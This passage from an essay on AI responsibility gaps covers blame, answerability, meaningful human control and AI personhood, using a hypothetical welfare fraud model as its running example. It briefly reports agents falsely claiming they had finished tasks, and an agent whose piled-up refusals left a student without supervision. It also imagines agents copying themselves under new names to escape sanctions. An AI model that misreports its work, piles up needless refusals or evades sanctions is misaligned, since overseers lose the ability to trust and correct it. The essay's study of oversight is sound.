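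Porter argues in defence that the risk is of a special kind. The machine may do surprising things that no human driver would do, while nobody has direct control, and being hurt by a machine may be worse for the victim. A fault that rarely matters in one car also exists in every other car of the same type, so many people face it. These are good reasons for regulators and manufacturers to be strict with themselves, but less convincing reasons to blame one passenger. Porter herself says that Jacinta can leave most of the moral assessment to the regulators.

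Requiring a good purpose seems reasonable for a welfare office, even if it is excessive for someone going to the shops. The office imposes the risk on 100,000 people at once, none of whom can take their claims elsewhere, and it has time and staff to consider whether it should.

Porter also thinks a more lenient standard would encourage what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to hide their responsibility. One could object that a strict standard won't prevent this, since any company can invent a noble purpose for its product. Porter replies that persuading people you had a good reason isn't the same as having one. That is true, but the distinction helps a victim only if someone can check whether the company really had a good reason.

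Luck is a problem too. The managers of two offices might buy the same model for the same inadequate reason, and by chance only one purchase makes anybody homeless. It seems odd to blame one manager more than the other for the same decision. Porter briefly answers with Michael Zimmerman's view that the unlucky manager isn't more blameworthy than the lucky one, but is blameworthy for more things. This works well enough as an account of what the two managers deserve, but only one of them will face an angry tenant, and the account gives the lucky one no particular reason to stop using the model.

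### Answering without fault

People who find Porter's standard of blame too harsh can still accept that delegators owe an answer. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* defends this position as "strict moral answerability". You owe an answer for a harm if you caused it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if you did everything the duty required.

His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions, and this driver caused one, so the child's parents may ask him to account for it. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control, as long as he acknowledges his part in it. But if he called the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the parents with contempt.

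To explain why, Kiener uses an idea of Gardner's. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and fail to do it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer keep this child safe, and the next best thing includes giving the parents an honest account. The analogy is imperfect because the driver took every precaution his duty demanded, so he hasn't failed to do anything. Kiener replies that the precautions had an aim, which wasn't met. He considers this the best explanation of what we expect from such a driver, but not a conclusive argument.

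Many people may contribute to a single accident involving AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for it, just as two burglars can each be fully to blame for the same robbery. We don't normally think a driver owes a victim less of an explanation because the car's designer owes one too.

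These cases therefore involve too much responsibility rather than too little. An evicted recipient might have claims on the manager who chose the cut-off, the developer who chose the training data, and a dozen other people, each of whom could send her to someone else. Kiener suggests that those who contributed more have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. In the welfare office, that would probably be the manager, since she decided what happens to people after they are flagged.

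### The earlier opportunity

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to AI agents. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, so checking each one would defeat the purpose of using it. Over some weeks it declines so many low-priority meetings that a student loses access to supervision, though no single refusal looks serious. Let us suppose that the group head has given sensible instructions and regularly reviewed the results.

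The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the group head has nothing to answer for, because people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to reasons they had no way of noticing. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group head had no chance to spot the problem when the agent sent a particular refusal, but she could have taken precautions beforehand against neglecting her students, which is a way of responding to the same reasons. Much of the paper is about what such precautions should look like. Similarly, perhaps nobody at the welfare office could have caught a certain false flag on the day, but the office had months before the launch to protect people from false flags in general.

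On this account, the office owes the student an answer even if the group head can't find out why the agent ranked her requests so low.

Baum and colleagues analyse only the case of a single person who delegates in a defined role. They say that covering institutions, or several people who share the oversight, would need further work. Most public uses of self-learning systems involve institutions or shared oversight, so the account needs something like Porter's levels before a recipient can use it to work out whom to ask.

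Luck also matters on this view. If two group heads are equally careful, only the one whose agent causes harm has to answer for it. This is easier to accept than letting luck determine who is blamed, because owing an explanation isn't a punishment and the other head's group has nothing to ask her about.

### Taking responsibility on

Goetze grants that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that some people must still take responsibility for it. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up, even though they didn't pour the gravy. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they hadn't understood what being a parent involves. Goetze calls the relationship behind this expectation "moral entanglement". It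 arises when there is no clear line between what you did and what someone or something else did.

Developers are entangled with their systems in this way because they choose the training data and the goal, and decide when training is finished. The people who deploy a system are also entangled with it. When it does harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened and change the system. They can also take some credit when it does good, like the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger.

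This describes familiar behaviour well, but it seems less suited to a welfare office. Goetze thinks an entanglement is stronger, and creates stronger duties, the more the connection matters to a person's identity. A parent therefore owes more than a citizen whose country has committed war crimes. By that measure, a manager who doesn't care about her job would owe an evicted recipient less than a devoted one would. It is more natural to say that both owe the recipient the same because they hold the same position. The manager's part in the arrangement is also clear, since she set the rule that a flag stops payments and could have set a different one.

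Someone could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, a reply to Sparrow. A person of high enough standing would sign a "blank check" for whatever the autonomous weapons do, even if only that agreement connects her to their actions. In return, she gets the prestige of her office. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the idea to all robots and the people who activate them. They consider it fair because those people accept responsibility voluntarily and before they know of any bad outcome, and they say it also acts as a deterrent. For example, someone who has to sign for a fraud model has a good reason to ask about its error rate first.

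Kiener (2022) objected to the original proposal, arguing that people can't become blameworthy just by saying they are. Blame implies fault. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she signed, and if she wasn't at fault, signing can't make her deserve it, any more than people become hateful by announcing that they deserve to be hated. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for any scheme under which a person volunteers for blame or punishment.

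Kiener compares volunteering to answer for a harm to making a promise, which creates an obligation that didn't exist before. He thinks people can volunteer even after the harm, provided they helped to develop or use the system. If a complete stranger claimed responsibility, the victims might reasonably feel insulted. Because people can also decline, Kiener would make accepting answerability a condition of holding certain posts. He wouldn't require people to accept punishment too, because punishing a faultless commander would be unjust, whereas asking her to explain herself is a much lighter burden.

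If strict moral answerability is correct, however, the head of a benefits office must already answer for her model's mistakes, whether or not she signs anything. Her signature would still be useful when a dozen people are all answerable, because a benefits recipient would know which of them to write to.

### What an answer is worth

This view may seem to weaken responsibility until little of it is left. An eyewitness to an accident also has to say what happened, but nobody calls her responsible for the accident. If the lorry driver did nothing wrong, perhaps he only has a duty to be considerate towards the parents. Königs, whose definition of responsibility excludes answerability, would presumably say that this view doesn't close the responsibility gap.

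Kiener replies that a witness gives a detached report, while the driver has to explain why he acted as he did, show that he took the parents' interests seriously and acknowledge that he was the one who hit their child. The parents have a right to demand this from him but not from passers-by. Kiener also distinguishes his view from strict liability, under which a company may have to pay however careful it was. The driver's care doesn't cancel his duty to answer, but it is a large part of what he can say in reply, and it can clear him of blame.

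Baum and colleagues describe answering for a decision as the step before blame. A delegator might offer a justification, which shows that the decision wasn't wrong, or an excuse, which concedes that it was wrong but shows that blaming her would be unfair. For instance, the benefits manager's excuse might be that she couldn't have known about a fault the developer concealed. If she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse, she is open to blame.

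None of this will satisfy people who want someone punished for an eviction, so Danaher's retribution gap remains. But on the view that whoever delegates must answer, a recipient who has lost her flat needs to show only that the system stopped her payments and that she was entitled to them. The office then has to give its reasons. If she had to prove that somebody was careless before anyone owed her a reply, she would usually fail, because she can't inspect the model, the test results or the minutes of the meeting at which the manager chose the cut-off.

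## The view that responsibility depends on designed human control

An office can owe a recipient an explanation even if nobody on its staff can give one. The manager may never have understood the model, and the engineers who do understand it work for another company. Defenders of meaningful human control want to deal with this before a system goes into use, by designing the system and the organisation around it so that somebody can fairly bear responsibility for what it does.

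### Four gaps with different causes

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate since Matthias has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps.

The culpability gap, the one Matthias described, concerns blameworthiness. Suppose a car crashes while driving itself. One company built it, a second wrote the software, a third supplied a learning component, and the training data came from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards and licensed the person inside. Each may have contributed to an avoidable crash and still have a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted or prevented it alone. This gap is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long had what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little and nobody can find a responsible individual.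 Opaque and unpredictable software makes this problem worse.

The moral accountability gap is a loss of people's ability to answer to one another for their decisions. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic model may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis. This is partly because even the designers can't fully follow how the model separates healthy from sick, and partly because companies keep their methods secret.

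Public bodies also have to justify themselves to a forum that can question and judge them, and the gap in this kind of responsibility has a mainly organisational cause. Much of the discretion caseworkers once had has moved to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain mistakes made by the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

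The active responsibility gap concerns forward-looking responsibility, so it exists before anything has gone wrong. Some people who build or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, and others know they do but lack the training or the will to act on it. An IT manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that someone else is responsible for their effects on privacy or well-being. A more transparent model might help the doctor, but it wouldn't change this manager's idea of her job.

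### Why partial remedies fall short

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the four gaps to criticise much of the earlier debate. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating a gap in culpability as new and intractable, and argue that it is an old problem that better design could reduce.

"Deflationists" think the problem is neither new nor serious. The philosophers Simpson and Müller point out that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, if everybody took reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for robots if failures are as rare as the technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge but not for a learning system, which is more or less what Königs conceded. They also don't want engineers to decide how much failure is tolerable.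 The welfare office's developer might truthfully say that it can't get the rate of false flags below 5% without missing more fraud, but whether 4,950 honest people should lose their payments for that reason isn't an engineering question.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't think a purely technical or legal fix would be enough. Experts may be able to explain a system's behaviour months after an accident, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it in time. Nor is an explanation always needed to assign blame. A car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is to blame for that decision, however opaque the software. No-fault compensation pays victims without showing who should have acted differently. A rich company can easily pay, and careless conduct that causes no provable harm goes unpunished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't oppose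 such reforms, but they want people to take on responsibility as well.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded such control without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it. Having a human "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control, because someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

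They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help an injured stranger sees the reason to go, but his decision process doesn't respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the decision process of the people who use it, and arrive at two conditions:

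- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they changed.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, and also understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for its behaviour.

A system can have an excellent record and still fail the tracking condition. In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classifies them all correctly. But it only detects snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. To discover this, someone has to change the background while keeping the animal the same.

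Their example of tracing is a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In an emergency she has no time to think, so she ought to check before the flight that the system will let her act as she should in one. If she doesn't, responsibility for a later crash can trace back to the missed check. But she also relies on engineers and inspectors, and if the fault was theirs, responsibility traces back to them.

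Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how tracing can fail even when somebody understands each thing that ought to be understood. In their example, a car manufacturer knows the limits of its self-driving system but uses its terms and conditions to make drivers accept responsibility for accidents. The driver knows she is responsible, but she overestimates the car and her own ability to take over in time.

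### Immediate and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also distinguish reasons by how close they are to a particular action. A pedestrian ahead is an immediate reason for a self-driving car to brake. The owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly is a more distant reason, which applies to the whole journey. The car might brake and merge correctly throughout the trip but still take a dangerous road that the owner would have avoided. Distant reasons can also belong to people outside the car, such as its designers or traffic policymakers.

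Looking for the distant reasons behind an accident identifies more people who may be responsible for it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads to develop them, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed this to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both deserve some of the blame, at least at first sight, and that both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

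At the hypothetical welfare office, evidence that a recipient is cheating is an immediate reason to stop her payments. More distant reasons include the office's purpose of supporting people entitled to help and its duty to treat all districts alike. To test for tracking, someone could take an old file and change only the address, to one in the district where inspectors used to concentrate. If the score rises, the model is responding to the inspectors' habits, much as the other program responded to snow.

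The tester could then change something that ought to matter, such as whether the recipient's rent is due tomorrow. The model can't respond to this if it has no data about rent. But the tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, including staff and rules, so the office could meet it by continuing to pay rent money until an investigator has read the file.

No statistical system responds correctly every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold. Whether the office's model meets that threshold depends heavily on which figure the office uses. About 86% of the people the model flags are honest, which is far too many if payments should stop only in response to good evidence of fraud. The model's overall accuracy of almost 95% sounds adequate, but it does not measure how often a flag is wrong.

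Tracing could fail here as with the self-driving car. The developer's engineers know the error rates but assume the office will answer for every decision. The manager accepts that, but she has heard "95% accurate" and believes most flags are right. Somebody with the authority to move the cut-off needs to learn what the figures mean before the launch. If the model changes every night, that person has to keep learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a system can be under meaningful human control if it reprograms itself in ways that may not demonstrably track people's reasons.

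Although this view makes responsibility depend on an informed person, its defenders argue that an office cannot escape responsibility through a bad design that leaves nobody informed. Like the pilot, the manager had an earlier duty to check, and if she neglected it, she should have known better. Porter also traces responsibility to earlier choices, but thinks the manager is responsible because she delegated, however good or bad the arrangements were. Defenders of meaningful human control are more interested in changing the arrangements so that questions of blame arise less often and are easier to answer.

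### Writing instructions for an AI agent

An AI agent can take a long series of defensible steps that add up to something its user would never have approved. The research leader's agent in the example from Baum and colleagues, whose refusals left a student without access to supervision, might also forward an unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague has a good reason to ask for it. After half a dozen such requests, confidential work is circulating widely. The leader can't check every message, and occasional reviews of general patterns are too coarse to protect her commitments. A human secretary would have learned from conversation and experience that students come first, but the agent lacks that background, so somebody has to put such priorities in writing for it.

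Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the delegator writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers:

- the agent's purposes, and which of them take priority;
- the actions, data and contacts that are off limits;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a human, such as high stakes or great uncertainty.

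The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. That could be its training, limits inside the software, or external safeguards such as a monitor that halts the agent.

Afterwards the delegator inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. After seeing a week's refusals, the research leader may realise she had always expected students to take priority over journalists but had never said so. She adds this, and the agent follows the new version. The agenda will never be complete, because new facts can overturn a sensible rule. For example, the agent may normally decline media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

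This can go wrong at four points:

1. Specification: the leader leaves out something her role required, such as the priority of students. She is at fault if she could reasonably have been expected to include it.
2. Translation: the agenda is good, but the software can't put it into a form that the agent can use. It might turn "students usually come first" into a rigid rule, for example. The developer has to answer.
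3. Compliance: the agent has a usable agenda and doesn't follow it. The developer has to answer for this too.
4. Inspection: nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda. The leader is at fault if she didn't bother, but the developer has to answer if the records were unreadable.

Under strict moral answerability, the leader owes the student an answer in any case, but the four points help to establish who else owes one and what went wrong. Compliance failures are already a practical problem. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents falsely reported that they had finished tasks. The researchers say that if current systems can't meet the requirements of effective oversight, people should postpone high-risk uses until the systems can.

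### Systems that state their reasons

Kevin Baum, that proposal's first author, had earlier helped defend a stricter arrangement for important decisions. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person should often make each such decision herself, advised by a system that states its reasons. They doubt that we can usually blame a system's buyers or developers for a single bad decision, because there may be too many of them, they may have been unable to foresee it, or they may have supplied the best system anyone could build.

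Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects April, a Black applicant, because of a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, so Herbert has good grounds for relying on it. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so on their view he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If the system had shown him that her university, hobbies and postcode counted against her, he could have become suspicious.

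Now suppose that Herbert had put April among his top three candidates but the system did not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, it is arbitrary whether he keeps his own ranking or follows the system's. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations is pointless when its output matches the human's judgment, and undermines the human's responsibility when it doesn't.

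That is too strong. Herbert could interview April again, and they admit that he could sometimes go by the system's track record. A reviewer at the welfare office who knows that most flags are false has a good reason to override one that she can't confirm. But without the system's reasons, she can't tell the recipient why the office suspected her. Reasons would also help the reviewer find the real fraudsters. She can call the employer if the flag rests on a gap between declared income and the employer's figures, and disregard the flag if it rests on an address.

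Such reasons may not be available. A neural network may contain nothing like a line of reasoning, or its reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow. Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives similar results for similar cases, and taking the reasons from that. They point out that human explanations of human actions are simplifications too. But a plausible reason that played no part in producing the flag could give a reviewer false confidence.

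Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that explanations aren't always necessary can be reconciled with this, because they were discussing the decision to put a system into use. The welfare manager can justify her cut-off, or fail to, without knowing why the model flagged any particular person, but whoever has to explain why one person's payment was stopped needs to know more.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, considers explanation from the affected person's point of view. A banker who refuses a loan on a system's advice, without knowing the grounds for it, fails in two ways. She doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she can't give the applicant the reasons he may rightly demand. Coeckelbergh thinks that only humans can really give reasons, so a system's technical explanation can help a person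 answer the applicant but can't replace that person's answer.

This makes the task easier in one respect, because people seldom expect a complete causal explanation from one another. The office therefore needn't account for every number in its model. It could ask recipients what they want to know, regardless of what the law entitles them to, but its staff need enough knowledge and time to answer. Where decisions come too fast for people to question them in time, Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to automate to that degree.

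### Whose reasons count?

At the welfare office, the city treasurer wants to save money, the investigators want to catch fraudsters, and the caseworkers want to keep people housed. A system that tracks one group's reasons may ignore another's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the relevant reasons be human ones, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control could serve bad ends.

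Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track good reasons, not merely the considerations that happen to move people. This creates a further difficulty, because according to many versions of consequentialism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for anybody. A recipient's need for her rent money would then be as much a reason for a passer-by as for the manager, and we couldn't tell who is responsible for the system from the fact that it responds to her need.

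Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles give them particular reasons. Perhaps everyone should care whether the recipient keeps her home, but running the office gives the manager a special duty not to stop her payments wrongly. This answer works well for a single delegator with a clear role. It doesn't settle what should happen when the treasurer's role conflicts with the caseworker's, although writing an agenda would at least force them to notice the conflict. Recipients have no role in running the system, so their interests count only as far as somebody else's duties cover them. Baum and colleagues want affected people to be able to challenge what an agent does, but they acknowledge that this takes recognised standing and resources, which no software design can supply.

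Veluwenkamp's requirement also implies that an office that wanted to frighten honest people out of claiming benefits, and got a model that did so, would lack meaningful control over it, because the model doesn't track good reasons. Yet few people would be easier to blame than the office's managers. The looser definition therefore seems better for deciding who is responsible, while the stricter one is more useful for deciding whether anyone should use the system.

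### Control that exists only on paper

Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal could encourage "oversight theatre", in which an office produces agendas, logs and inspection reports that nobody uses. They say that their requirements make the pretence easier to recognise but can't prevent it. The pretence could even leave people worse off. A reviewer's signature on every stopped payment makes it look as if someone was in control, but experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that. If the reviewer lacked the time or knowledge to check, she becomes a scapegoat, which is one of the things the tracing condition was meant to prevent.

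The tracking condition helps somewhat here because an auditor can test it. She could submit the same files twice with different addresses, or add files of people the office knows to be honest and count how many payments stop. She could also ask when an inspection last led anyone to change the cut-off or the rules. If none ever has, and the model has been flagging six honest people for every fraudster since the launch, the inspections aren't controlling anything.

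## The view that the machine or the group bears a share

Suppose an investigation of the hypothetical welfare office finds that everyone there did roughly what the job required. The engineers reported the error rates, the treasurer set a savings target, the manager relied on a consultant's summary, and the reviewer had two minutes for each file. An honest recipient still lost her flat. If each of them deserves only a little blame, the total can seem far too small for the harm done to her. Some philosophers and lawyers would therefore assign a share of the responsibility to the model itself or to the office as a whole.

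### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set aside whether machines have feelings, free will or minds, and consider only what an observer can see them do. For them, something is an agent if it has three features:

- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
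- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system is a moral agent if its actions can also cause good or evil. A welfare model that updates itself every night would probably qualify, and Porter notes that an email filter would too.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it. Suppose the office's threshold lets the model flag at most 5% of honest recipients. When the updates raise the figure to 8%, the office can conclude that the model has gone wrong and withdraw it before anyone works out who was at fault. This is sensible, but engineers could already say that a machine had failed its specification, and calling it evil adds little.

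Porter objects that a malarial mosquito would also be a moral agent by this test, though nobody thinks it acts immorally when it infects a sleeping child. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, because they already allow that animals can be moral agents without free will or mental states. Porter's other objection is harder to answer. Floridi and Sanders show that a machine can be the causal source of a harm, but then treat it as the moral source, as if the harm had come from the machine's own practical reasoning.

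They separate morality from responsibility, so even if they are right, the model bears none of the blame for the lost flat.

### Many hands

According to an essay on AIhub, the problem of many hands goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Writing about government, Thompson thought we should ask what each official contributed and whether they did so willingly, rather than blame whoever was at the top or everybody collectively.

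In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The welfare office could run into all four. The developer of its model might keep ownership, refuse liability in the contract, and describe false flags as a normal property of statistics.

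In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for a responsible individual when many people contribute to an outcome. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In one example, two factory owners each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish in a river. Owner A decides first, and B knows what A did. If A dumps the pollutant, the fish die and neither owner is responsible in this sense. B could no longer save them, and A couldn't have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped too. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

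There can be more levels when more people are involved. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and a bad outcome follows, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than *n*. A welfare manager who let flags stop payments without assigning anyone to check them would be in A's position. If she had appointed a reviewer with the power to override the flags, someone could have prevented each wrongful stop.

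This is a useful way to examine an arrangement, but the definition ignores what each agent knew. A reviewer who could have overridden a false flag counts as responsible even if nothing in the file suggested the flag was false. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the responsible agent is human, since a machine could be one of the agents acting in turn.

### The office as an agent

Thompson's advice works badly when many small failings add up to a disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. List (2021) takes this case from Philip Pettit and argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the company itself should have been held responsible, in addition to any individuals.

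One might think that "the company" is only shorthand for its members. List replies that we often can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as having goals and beliefs, and that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a committee of three, rather than a single manager, had bought the welfare model, voting separately on each requirement:

| | Accurate enough? | Fair to every district? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
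|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it meets all three requirements |

The office buys a model that every committee member thought it should reject. The members may still be to blame for accepting the result of a procedure that allows this. But if a recipient asks why the office considered the model good enough, no member can say that she thought so herself.

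List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choice. Many companies meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees. We can give such a company reasons, and it can respond with reasons of its own. A welfare office with lawyers and a complaints procedure could do the same.

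List extends the argument to machines. No AI system he knew of met the conditions, but he sees no reason in principle why one couldn't, since what matters is what an agent can do, not what it is made of. He concedes that a company consists of people, who can do its moral reasoning, whereas people only build and operate a machine. This difference seems to weaken the analogy considerably. The welfare model, which calculates fraud scores, can't consider whether a week is long enough for a frightened recipient to find her payslips.

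An AI agent built on a language model is a less clear case, because it can discuss such a question at length. But its reply may not reflect what led it to close a file, and the condition requires it to act on its judgments as well as state them.

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility. He wants to stop people from escaping the consequences of risky decisions by saying that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent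 reason to hold the group responsible. There is such a reason in the welfare office's case, because the office chose the model and let the model stop payments.

### One problem or two?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI is one of these two older problems. Which one depends on what we take the machine to be. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as part of a responsible collective. If it can't bear responsibility, whether or not we call it a moral agent, the only candidates are the humans who each contributed something, which is the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda thinks that AI does add new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems affect more people than other technologies do because they are so numerous and widespread.

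The argument fits the welfare office well, but it is less convincing where one person does nearly everything. A programmer might build a trading agent alone, train it on her own records and run it on her own account. If it harms someone in a way she couldn't have foreseen, she may have an excuse that doesn't depend on how many people were involved. Matthias's argument was about this kind of unpredictability. Few people work so independently, since even a lone programmer usually starts from someone else's model, but a reduction meant to be general has to cover her case too.

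A machine could also belong to a responsible group without being responsible itself. Whether AI systems could be members of group agents was one of the questions on the programme of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop held by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI in July 2025. When the model flags an honest recipient and nobody looks at the file, no employee believes that she is cheating. The office still treats her as a suspect, because it acts on the flag as it used to act on a caseworker's belief. On this account, the office has made a mistaken judgment through one of its parts, and it is responsible for that judgment even though the part is a computer.

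### Electronic persons

Legal personhood is a more practical idea because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can reason morally. In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament suggested it for some sophisticated robots. According to the blog post *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), British tabloids used the suggestion to portray the EU as absurd. In a non-binding 2017 text, the Parliament recommended that the European Commission explore making the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

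Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, develop the idea for AI agents that have no owner. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a machine could be sued without having the right to vote. Their model is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad and hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms somebody, there may be no one to sue. As a legal person, the agent would have to register and hold money or insurance, and a court could seize the money or cancel the registration.

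Requiring every agent to have an owner or guardian would be simpler. Leibo and colleagues reply that an owner may escape liability by arguing that she couldn't foresee what the agent did, and that some owners will be dead or hidden. The law can deal with the first problem by making owners pay regardless of fault, as List suggests, but missing owners are a more serious problem.

Unlike a ship, an AI agent can copy itself and return under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore want the companies that supply the underlying models to check each agent's credentials and refuse service to sanctioned agents. That might work, but it relies on companies that a court can already find. If those companies can turn away an unregistered agent, a legislature could hold them responsible for serving one, and the agent might not need to be a legal person.

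The welfare office has an address and a budget, so its model doesn't need to be a person either.

### The shield objection

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue against making a purely artificial system a legal person. A machine can't suffer, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it as it would a human. It owns nothing unless people arrange for it to, so whoever sets it up decides how much its victims can recover. The people who profit from the machine can also point to it as the party to sue.

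Suppose the developer registered the welfare model as an electronic person with a fund of €100,000, and wrongly stopped payments then cost recipients €1.5 million in rent arrears, fees and lost flats. If the model alone were liable, recipients would get less than seven cents for every euro they lost, and the developer would keep what the office paid for the software.

Defenders of personhood can reply that companies also limit their owners' losses, and that few people want to abolish companies. Bryson and colleagues think lawmakers have already extended legal personhood too far in some cases. Bryson also distinguishes a purely artificial system from an organisation that includes humans. The distinction matters because a company's directors can fear disgrace or prison even when the company can't.

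Leibo and colleagues answer the point about punishment by citing an argument from game theory that sanctions could deter machines that own property, because they would have something to lose. This would work only if designers built the machine to protect its property, so deterrence would still depend on people. To compensate victims, regulators could require a much larger fund or compulsory insurance. But one of the precedents that Leibo and colleagues offer supports the objection. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, and the arrangement appealed to owners partly because it limited their liability to the value of the fund.

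Personhood therefore looks defensible as a last resort for agents whose owners nobody can find. Where there is an owner, a fund should supplement the owner's liability.

### Sharing without subtracting

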